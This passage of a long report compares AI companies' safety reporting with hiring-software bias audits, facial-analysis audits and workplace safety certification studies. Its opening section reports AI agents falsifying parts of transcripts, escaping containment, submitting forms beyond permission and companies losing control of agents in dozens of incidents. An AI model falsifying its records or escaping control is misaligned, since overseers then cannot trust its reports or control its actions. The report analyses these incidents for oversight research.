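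Monitors also depend on accurate records of what agents do. METR found that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. Even if that remains true, a monitor that passed a test on July's agents may miss more with Astra, which is harder to monitor.

Anthropic's filter combines the two approaches by blocking an action without waiting for a person to decide. It would probably have been more useful against the escapes disclosed in July than against the actions reported in October, because a model with permission to browse can submit a form it shouldn't without escaping.

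### A resignation and a lawsuit

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson's criticism carries some weight because the person in charge of a company's safety reports can compare them with what the company does. Outsiders can't easily test a claim about culture, but the published record gives both sides some support. The decision to let the June run continue, and the 29 days between recording the Medicare breach and reporting it, suggest that safety concerns did not always lead to prompt action. But OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face attack and delayed parts of its work on Astra. Those pauses came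 after serious harm, so they are weaker evidence of how the company responds to a warning alone.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

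Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in over 80 incidents during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of them. If that is right, the published cases covered at most a third of the incidents. The figures don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, or how many of them led to a fix.

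California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants together, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

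### Limits of the evidence from incidents

These incidents show that some risk remained at two companies that document risks extensively, but not that the documentation caused the harm or took resources away from fixes. Comparing these companies with ones that document less would be hard, because a company that keeps poor records may not know how many incidents it has had. Anthropic's January incident would have gone uncounted if the company hadn't kept the transcripts and searched them again. A rising number of published cases could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are running more agents, or that companies are searching for incidents more thoroughly.

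Publishing or reporting an incident can also lead to repairs. OpenAI's email prompted work on the Medicare portal, and its report of a flaw in the shared service helped the software's developer fix it for other users. IANS reported that Claude's actions on government websites prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

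A frank incident report carries the same legal risk as a frank register entry. For example, OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June could help California argue that the attack was foreseeable. METR acknowledged a similar problem with its investigation report, which it worried might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

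## Public audits of hiring software and facial analysis

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish about their agents' behaviour. Other AI products have faced public audits, in which somebody measures a product's performance and publishes the result so that customers, journalists and regulators can press for a fix. In 2018, two researchers published, on their own initiative, the error rates of three companies' facial analysis software, and the companies released better versions within seven months. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of software that screens job applicants, but there is still no good evidence on whether that software has become fairer.

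### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for an employer that uses such a tool:

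- It must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias by race and sex every year.
- It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a city agency, enforces the law. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

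The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the software advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of advancing people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

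US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law does not require any particular action based on an audit's results. The warehouse could post its ratio of 0.75, notify its candidates, keep using the same software and still comply.

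Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected woman might sue. But Local Law 144 itself requires only the first of the five stages, a dated record of the risk. It relies on publicity for the other four. In theory, candidates will avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers and their suppliers towards fairer ones.

### Searching for the audits

Publishing audits helps only if people can find them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

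| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Some of the 95% of employers with no posted audit may have no hiring software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the law. Two companies can use the same product and have different duties, because one gives its score more weight than the other does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. The students also searched only about four months after the law took effect, and could not see notices that employers send after someone applies.

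The researchers then contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it had stopped using its hiring tools for New York jobs to comply, so the law may have led to some remediation. Whether this made hiring fairer depends on the people who took over the screening, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

The audits that employers posted were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

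Employers have a financial reason not to post an audit. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. A posted ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in such a case, a risk employers avoid by not posting an audit. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law can make it less risky for a company to withhold data than to reduce discrimination.

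### Why a second audit may not reveal a fix

A yearly audit could in principle show whether a tool has become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues looked for such evidence in all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which were published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single low ratio places an audit in this group, and one report can contain dozens of ratios, so the figure is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386.

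The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but found 2024 counterparts for only 13. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others used newer data or mixed the two. Reports often lacked a version number or other details that would show whether the supplier had changed the software. Some employers or auditors also posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. If the warehouse's ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether somebody had fixed the tool or the auditor had used a different group of applicants.

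A published ratio may not describe the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there isn't enough real data. At least one audit used applicant scores generated by a random number function, which would tend to make any tool look fair.

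Missing answers add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 50 people applied to the warehouse without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, and the impact ratio would be 0.56. If the software advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.19.

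Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled those who had answered, the share fell to 28%.

Part of the problem is that the city's rules let the auditor, or a standards body, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

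### The Comptroller's review and a more active agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after reviewing the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

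According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It will train staff, send complaints to the right place and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of tools.

Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches recruiters use a tool can judge whether they rely on its score. Apart from this, better enforcement would mainly produce more complete audits and notices. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.5 could still satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing the figure.

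Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. The department has since become more assertive. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws on AI. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

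New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including during hiring, and a report with any recommendations. The law doesn't require anyone to act on the findings, and it expires once the mayor and the council's speaker receive the report.

### Gender Shades

The facial analysis audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. A company could do very well on such a set even if its software often failed on darker-skinned people.

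The researchers therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each person as male or female and, using a dermatologists' scale for classifying skin, as lighter- or darker-skinned. They then submitted the photographs to commercial services that guess a person's gender, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.

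*Gender Shades* found that the worst service misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Reporting the groups separately was essential because an overall error rate would have hidden most of the failures.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added services from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

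| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies had updated their software within seven months of the first audit. The software's overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The risk had reached the fourth stage of the five-stage scale because somebody had tested the effect of the changes. IBM's fix was only partial, since its software still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six.

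These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018, not any company's current software. In December 2019, NIST published a larger test of a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It included 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False matches were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The results show that large racial gaps remained common in a closely related technology, though not that the earlier fixes had failed.

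### Why the results differed

*Gender Shades* named the companies that built the software, and those companies could repair it. Most employers covered by Local Law 144 lease their tools from suppliers, which have no duties under the law. The warehouse could stop using its software, switch to another product or give the score less weight, but it probably couldn't retrain the model.

The facial analysis companies also couldn't keep the results private. Anyone could buy access to their services, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission or data. But under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor, decides whether the law applies and posts the result on its own website.

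Public pressure was probably much stronger too. A customer or journalist could easily understand that a product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women, and could compare it with two rival products. New York's audits, by contrast, are scattered across the websites of employers and software suppliers, mostly as tables with little explanation. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

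The second measurement came after the updates, so it could not have caused them, although companies may have expected somebody to check. It was useful mainly as evidence of how the software had changed. The researchers used the same photographs and the same task both times, so the error rates were comparable. Without the second test, the public would have had to rely on each company's own account of its improvements.

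### Other explanations for the improvement

Publicity from *Gender Shades* may not have caused all of the improvement. Facial analysis was improving quickly at the time, and the three companies might have released better versions anyway. The large gains for darker-skinned women don't show which explanation is right, because the software made most of its mistakes on that group and almost any general improvement would have helped them most.

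The results for Amazon and Kairos are better evidence that publicity mattered. Amazon had ample money and expertise, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women in August 2018 was close to IBM's and Face++'s in the first audit. If general progress had been enough to lower error rates, Amazon's should have fallen as well.

But the first audit did not test Amazon's or Kairos's software on these photographs, so their software may also have improved by an unknown amount. Five companies is also a very small sample, and the differences between the two groups were not always large. IBM, which the first audit had named, did only 5.5 percentage points better than Kairos.

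The companies might also have tailored their fixes to the test. Both audits used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its score by training on similar official portraits without doing much better on pictures taken on a street or in a dim room. *Actionable Auditing* can't rule this out. A test with new photographs of different people would have provided stronger evidence.

Even a real improvement in accuracy might not have reduced harm much. A shop that used the software to guess its customers' gender would have made fewer mistakes, but customers who objected to the guessing would have been no better off. The audit measured errors on a test and did not examine how people were affected when companies used the products.

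*Gender Shades* may also be unusual. It became well known partly because companies responded to it, and audits that companies ignore attract less attention, so its success doesn't show how often public audits lead to fixes. Publicity probably made the three companies act sooner, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement it caused.

### Would a minimum ratio help?

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. If the minimum were 0.8, the warehouse would have to change its software or use it differently to raise the ratio for women from 0.75 to at least 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits that preserves old versions and records each tool's version number, so that outsiders could check whether a repaired tool had improved.

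A minimum would also give employers a stronger reason to manipulate the figure. They could choose a favourable period, pool their data with a company that had better results, or decide that the law didn't cover their software. Wright and colleagues would therefore also have the law cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claimed to give the result.

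## Certificates, safety audits and injury rates in other industries

*Gender Shades* tested products, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its risks. That standard is too new for outcome studies, but researchers have studied similar certificates for workplace safety and environmental protection for many years. The best evidence in their favour comes from the United States, where certified workplaces later had about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses than similar uncertified workplaces. Other studies found an effect only in some industries, or no effect.

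### Certified workplaces in the United States

OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, was a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required organisations to have certain processes but set no limit on how much harm could occur, so a factory with many injuries could earn a certificate if it had the required processes.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau surveys nearly 230,000 randomly selected workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to respond. Ten certifiers supplied the details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*,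 a podcast episode from the certification company LRQA. The analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022). It probably covered so few because the random survey often missed a workplace either before or after it was certified.

Certified workplaces could be safer for two reasons. Workplaces that are already safe may be more likely to seek a certificate (a selection effect), or earning the certificate may make a workplace safer (a treatment effect). Either effect can help a buyer who wants a safe supplier, but certification prevents injuries only if there is a treatment effect.

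Viswanathan and colleagues found both. In an early version of their study, each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds of it adopting the standard within two years.

To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each workplace was to seek certification, given its characteristics, and paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek it. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period.

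Suppose a bottling plant has 10 injuries a year before certification and 6 a year afterwards. Over the same period, a similar plant without certification goes from 10 to 7.5, perhaps because the whole industry bought safer machines. The certified plant would probably have had 7.5 injuries without certification, so the certificate's effect is a fall from 7.5 to 6, or 20%. Comparing only the certified plant's injuries before and after would put the effect at 40%.

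The estimate for all injuries and illnesses was the same. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%. In the early version, the estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to be very useful.

Certified workplaces had fewer injuries, even though the standard did not require this, which is good evidence that management-system certificates reflect more than paperwork. On the five-stage scale, this shows an effect that held in use, but it applies to each workplace's whole safety system, not to the treatment of any one risk.

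### What could still bias the estimate

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. A new plant manager who cares about safety may seek a certificate and replace the old machines in the same year. Researchers would then attribute to the certificate a drop in injuries that the new machines caused. Random assignment would solve this problem, and researchers have used it to study auditors and inspectors, but the workplaces in this study chose to be certified.

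The injury figures are also incomplete. Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety agency, told the US Congress that the bureau's survey captures an estimated 40% to 70% of cases. Certification could change how carefully a company records injuries, which would bias the comparison if certified and uncertified workplaces missed different shares of cases.

Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 60 of them. After certification, managers worry about spoiling a good record, and the factory records only 48. Recorded injuries have fallen by 20%, but the true number hasn't changed. Certification could also hide a real improvement. If the true number fell by 25%, to 75, but certification led the factory to record 80% of its injuries, it would still report 60.

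The study also does not explain why injuries fell. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee for workplace safety, says in LRQA's podcast that it would be valuable to learn which changes at certified organisations caused the improvement. The outside audit might have caused it, or the management system might have worked equally well without an auditor. BSI, which sells certification, describes the research as conclusive proof that such a standard works, which is too strong a claim for a study of about 300 workplaces that volunteered.

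### Builders in Canada

Canadian provinces run the Certificate of Recognition (COR) programme, which certifies employers that pass an audit of their safety management system. Researchers can measure injury rates using workers' compensation claims, which insurers collect separately from the audit.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that the rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker away from work, fell 12% to 14% more at certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta than at other firms. The institute's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* describes an earlier comparison of 5,106 certified firms with about 205,000 others in British Columbia.

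The most recent study covers Ontario. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, used the same general approach as the American researchers. Macpherson and McLeod matched 346 certified firms with 310 similar firms over the years 2009 to 2020, with these results:

| Type of injury | Change at certified firms relative to similar firms | 95% confidence interval |
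|---|---|---|
| Lost-time injuries | 28% lower | 16% to 37% lower |
| High-impact injuries | 20% lower | 3% to 34% lower |
| Injuries without lost time | No difference | 8% lower to 8% higher |

The results fit a real reduction in the more serious injuries better than they fit reclassification alone. The last row might suggest that some firms had merely changed how they classified injuries, since a roofer's sprained ankle may not count as a lost-time injury if the employer offers desk work the next morning. But injuries without lost time should then have become more common, and they did not. High-impact injuries, which are harder to reclassify, also fell.

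However, the researchers found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured selection may account for some of the effect in construction firms. McLeod was more confident in an interview with ConstructConnect, a construction news service, describing a "consistent safety effect" in all four provinces studied.

Canada's programme also provides some evidence about which parts of an audit matter. Firms need a score of at least 80% to be certified, and those that scored 96% or more had clearly different injury rates from those that barely passed. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* reports that most of the difference came from six of the audit's 14 elements, including inspections, workplace hazard control, and "records and statistics". Good records may help a firm find and fix hazards, or they may be common at firms that are careful about everything.

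Financial incentives make the results harder to interpret. McLeod's *COR Evaluation Report* compared Alberta firms of similar size in the same industries. Certified firms there can earn rebates on their insurance premiums, which depend partly on the cost of their claims. A firm can therefore save money by preventing injuries or by discouraging injured workers from filing claims.

### Star ratings in South Africa

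South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) rated workplaces from one to five stars. The rating depended on auditors' scores for about 300 components and on the workplace's rate of lost-time injuries. Some components were very concrete, such as a rule that a stack of goods could be no higher than three times the shortest side of its base.

Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, surveyed manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999. Hedlund counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, because these are harder to hide than minor injuries. The table compares the numbers that 234 companies reported with the numbers expected at the national rate for manufacturing. NOSCAR is an award for a few of the best five-star companies.

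| Rating | Deaths reported | Deaths expected | Disabling injuries reported | Disabling injuries expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 5 | 5.2 | 20 | 44.7 |
| Four stars | 15 | 12.8 | 28 | 136 |
| Five stars | 9 | 13.5 | 45 | 176 |
| NOSCAR | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | 59.7 |
| All, including two-star companies | 29 | 37.6 | 107 | 419 |

The companies reported about three-quarters fewer disabling injuries than expected. Hedlund concluded that the star rating was a "sound although imperfect" predictor of serious injuries and that the prevention programme was a plausible reason for the lower rates.

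The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A company could not win or keep a NOSCAR award if a worker died, which helps to explain why the NOSCAR companies reported no deaths. The other companies had 29 deaths against 31.7 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Including the NOSCAR companies makes the programme look better than it should, though excluding them is somewhat unfair to NOSA, since some may have avoided deaths by being safe.

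Another oddity is that disabling injuries were much rarer than expected, while deaths were only slightly rarer. The two may have different causes, as Hedlund suggests. The difference may also arise because the companies reported their own injuries in a postal survey, while the expected numbers came from official statistics. Companies with low ratings were also less likely to reply.

Some companies could deceive the auditors. Auditors looked back only 365 days, so one safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse. A sizeable minority of respondents thought they could hide a sensitive problem from a NOSA auditor. These respondents' companies tended to have worse attitudes to safety, but did not have significantly lower ratings.

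Earlier research on star ratings in South African mines was more critical. In 1988, Eisner and Leger found that injury rates had fallen at top-rated mines while death rates had stayed the same, and they suspected that the ratings encouraged mines to underreport injuries. They also found no link between a mine's stars and its accident rate. Hedlund replies that most mines already had four or five stars, so the ratings varied too little for the researchers to detect a link.

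### Weak results in Spain and Iran

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified Spanish companies with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while the others had 62. The certified companies also had fewer serious accidents, but more deaths. The researchers concluded that certification was "only loosely related" to better safety.

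Part of the explanation is that companies in dangerous industries, such as construction and metalworking, were more likely to be certified. This makes certification look less effective than it is unless researchers compare companies within the same industry. Among builders, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 186. But the certified builders were larger, and larger companies tended to have fewer minor accidents.

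The finding seems to conflict with the American one, in which safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but both could be true. Foundries may seek certificates more often than offices do, and the safest foundries may seek them more often than other foundries. The Spanish study also used data from only one point in time, so it could not show whether companies improved after they were certified.

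They put considerable weight on the finding that certification, industry and company size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents. But this figure doesn't measure how many accidents certification prevents. Accidents depend heavily on chance, so a safety measure that prevented a fifth of them could still explain very little of the difference between companies.

The Iranian evidence is much thinner. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers from 1999 to 2009 and found no overall effect. The average injury rate at one certified company fell from 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, while the rates at the other two hardly changed.

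Even the successful case is doubtful, because that company's rate had already dropped from 20.3 to 15.9 in the two years before the year of certification. The lack of an overall effect is also unconvincing. One of the certified companies averaged only eight or nine injuries a year, so a 20% improvement would have prevented fewer than two injuries a year, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The researchers add that companies may have deliberately left some injuries unregistered, especially after certification.

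Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 US-listed manufacturers and found that their safety performance improved after certification. It improved more at companies with complex operations whose steps depended closely on one another.

### Certificates for environmental management

Environmental programmes have also had mixed results. ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of OHSAS 18001. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

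*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reached a much less favourable conclusion about Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice, but at the time the association did not require outside audits or expel members that fell short. The paper found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies. This suggests that a promise to follow a code is not enough by itself, but it doesn't prove that outside audits made ISO 14001 work, because the two programmes differed in many ways.

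Averages can also hide differences between companies with the same certificate. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite Aravind and Christmann (2011) among several studies suggesting that the benefit of a management standard depends largely on how well a company implements it. Poor implementation is called policy–practice decoupling. If certified companies start with equal injury rates, and half implement the standard properly and cut injuries by 40% while the rest change nothing, the average reduction is 20%. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether a company has implemented the standard properly.

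### What audits ask companies to fix

An auditor can reduce injuries by finding a hazard that the company then removes. But auditors can also ask for a missing signature or an updated form. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines this problem by classifying 327 corrective actions that followed safety audits.

TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues* reports that about 16% of the corrective actions were strongly connected to the hazard in the audit question. TapRooT sells training in accident investigation, and its post takes the figure from social media without naming the study, though the number of corrective actions matches. If an auditor asks whether a warehouse protects pedestrians from forklifts, a barrier between the vehicles and the walkway would be strongly connected to the hazard, but a new date on the traffic plan would not.

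A share of 16% is about 52 of the 327 actions. Some of the other 275 may also have helped, since even a weakly connected action, such as a refresher course for drivers, may prevent an accident. The figure doesn't show how many injuries any of the actions prevented, so it doesn't contradict the American study. One barrier in the right place could prevent more injuries than a hundred corrected forms, so an audit that mostly produces paperwork may still make a workplace safer.

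In *Twice as likely to die*, Wassenaar (2024) cites *Audit masquerade* and other research to argue that generic audit questions can lead to corrective actions that miss the real problem. Wassenaar recommends that auditors watch people work, talk to them and compare what they do with the written procedure. The title refers to New Zealand's workplace death rate, which is about twice Australia's. The two countries differ in many ways besides auditing, so the comparison doesn't show that auditing has failed.

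Preparing for an audit can also take time away from safety. In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, Blewett and O'Keeffe identify several ways safety audits fail, including "paperwork for the sake of the audit" and pursuing a high score instead of a safe workplace. They conclude that these audits have become a ritual.

Audits can miss even obvious dangers. Hedlund describes a textile factory in Karachi that earned a certificate covering health and safety three weeks before a fire killed at least 262 workers in 2012. The factory had locked emergency exits and barred windows. At a Swedish plant, a worker died just after the certifier DNV approved the plant's management system. DNV replied that it had certified only that the system existed, not that the plant had put it into practice. These cases show that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety, though they don't show how often certification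 fails.

### Documents that let work begin

Some safety documents have a practical purpose that has little to do with safety. For example, a contract may forbid a builder from digging until the client has received a risk assessment. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) call such a document an "enabling device" because it allows work to begin.

An enabling device can also control a risk. Before workers enter a storage tank, for instance, a supervisor may have to sign a permit that requires a safe oxygen reading, and nobody goes in if the reading is too low. The device becomes dangerous when the document is enough to start the work whatever the conditions are. For example, a builder might copy an old risk assessment, send it to the client and start digging next to an unmarged gas pipe. The client could then reasonably believe that somebody had dealt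 with the risk, so the document could leave the workers worse off than no document at all.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a written plan can make an assumption seem more real and let people feel they have solved a problem when they haven't. Managers may eventually manage the document instead of the risk. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

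An AI company's system card could work in the same way. Suppose a company's card for a new model reports that 12% of jailbreak attempts succeed. One could check whether the card describes a real check by asking what result would have delayed the release. If the company had decided in advance to wait until the rate was below 5%, the test would work like the oxygen reading. If it would have released the model on schedule even at 40%, the card would work like the builder's copied risk assessment.

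The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. xAI was able to release Grok 4 without a model card, and OpenAI's delays to Astra suggest that the state of the safeguards mattered as well as the documents. The internal report that senior staff approve before a release is probably closer to an enabling device than the public model card is.

System cards may play this role more often for customers. A hospital's purchasing rules could require a system card for any AI model its staff use. An administrator could file the card, and doctors could start using the model the next day, without anyone having read the pages on medical errors.

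### Which conditions hold for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 has much in common with the workplace safety standards, so certification could plausibly reduce some AI harms, particularly at companies that implement it well. But several conditions that may have helped safety certificates work, or let researchers measure their effects, are weaker or missing in AI.

| Condition in workplace safety | Does it hold for AI? |
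|---|---|
| Employers or insurers count injuries separately from the certificate | Mostly not, because companies keep their own incident records and publish only some of them |
| Injuries have a common measure, such as cases per 200,000 hours worked | Only for specific harms, such as leaked addresses per million conversations |
| Injured workers usually know that they have been hurt | Often not, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made a mistake |
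| Injuries can raise an employer's insurance premiums | Less often, because many of the people harmed are outsiders who may never claim |
| Many hazards stay much the same between audits | Often not, because a supplier can change a model overnight |
| Researchers can match hundreds of certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones | Perhaps for companies that use AI, but not for the few that build the most capable models |

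Separate injury counts are probably the most important of these conditions for researchers. They can be incomplete, as the American survey shows, but a company can't improve them just by choosing an easier objective for its management system. In AI, outsiders may not know how many incidents there were. California alleges that OpenAI had not disclosed most of its incidents. If a certified AI company reported fewer incidents than its competitors, its systems might be safer or it might disclose less.

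Government inspectors also enforce workplace safety laws, whether or not an employer has a certificate. Hedlund concludes that voluntary audits cannot replace this enforcement. The injury studies therefore show what certification can add to existing laws and inspections. Certification may do less good in areas of AI where inspectors have few or no powers.

The effect of certification may be easiest to start measuring in privacy, because EU law already requires companies to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, which keeps its own records. Researchers could match retailers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with similar uncertified retailers and compare how many chatbot-related breaches each group reported before and after certification. They would have to check whether certified retailers had become better at noticing breaches, because reported breaches could then rise even if fewer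 occurred.

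## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

The workplaces in the certification studies chose whether to seek a certificate, so researchers could not be sure that the certificate caused the improvement. Experiments reduce this problem by randomly assigning audits or types of audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories polluted less under a system that no longer let them choose and pay their own auditors. In California, workplaces that the government picked at random for a safety inspection later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces it did not pick.

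### Why random choice matters

Simple comparisons can make inspections look better or worse than they are. Levine explained in testimony to the US Congress (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012) that inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so comparing them with uninspected workplaces can make inspections look harmful. But injury rates usually fall back after a sudden rise even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the benefit of inspections.

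Voluntary programmes have a similar problem. One US government programme admits only workplaces whose injury rates are below their industry's average. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods in the hope of joining, and supposes that the methods do nothing. After two years, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved.

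Matching similar workplaces, as the American certification study did, may not solve this problem. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that inspection studies that rely on matching can be highly inaccurate. On average, a lottery spreads careful managers, old machines and bad luck evenly across the two groups, along with differences that nobody recorded.

### Gujarat's ordinary audits

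In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and recommended improvements. The report went to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

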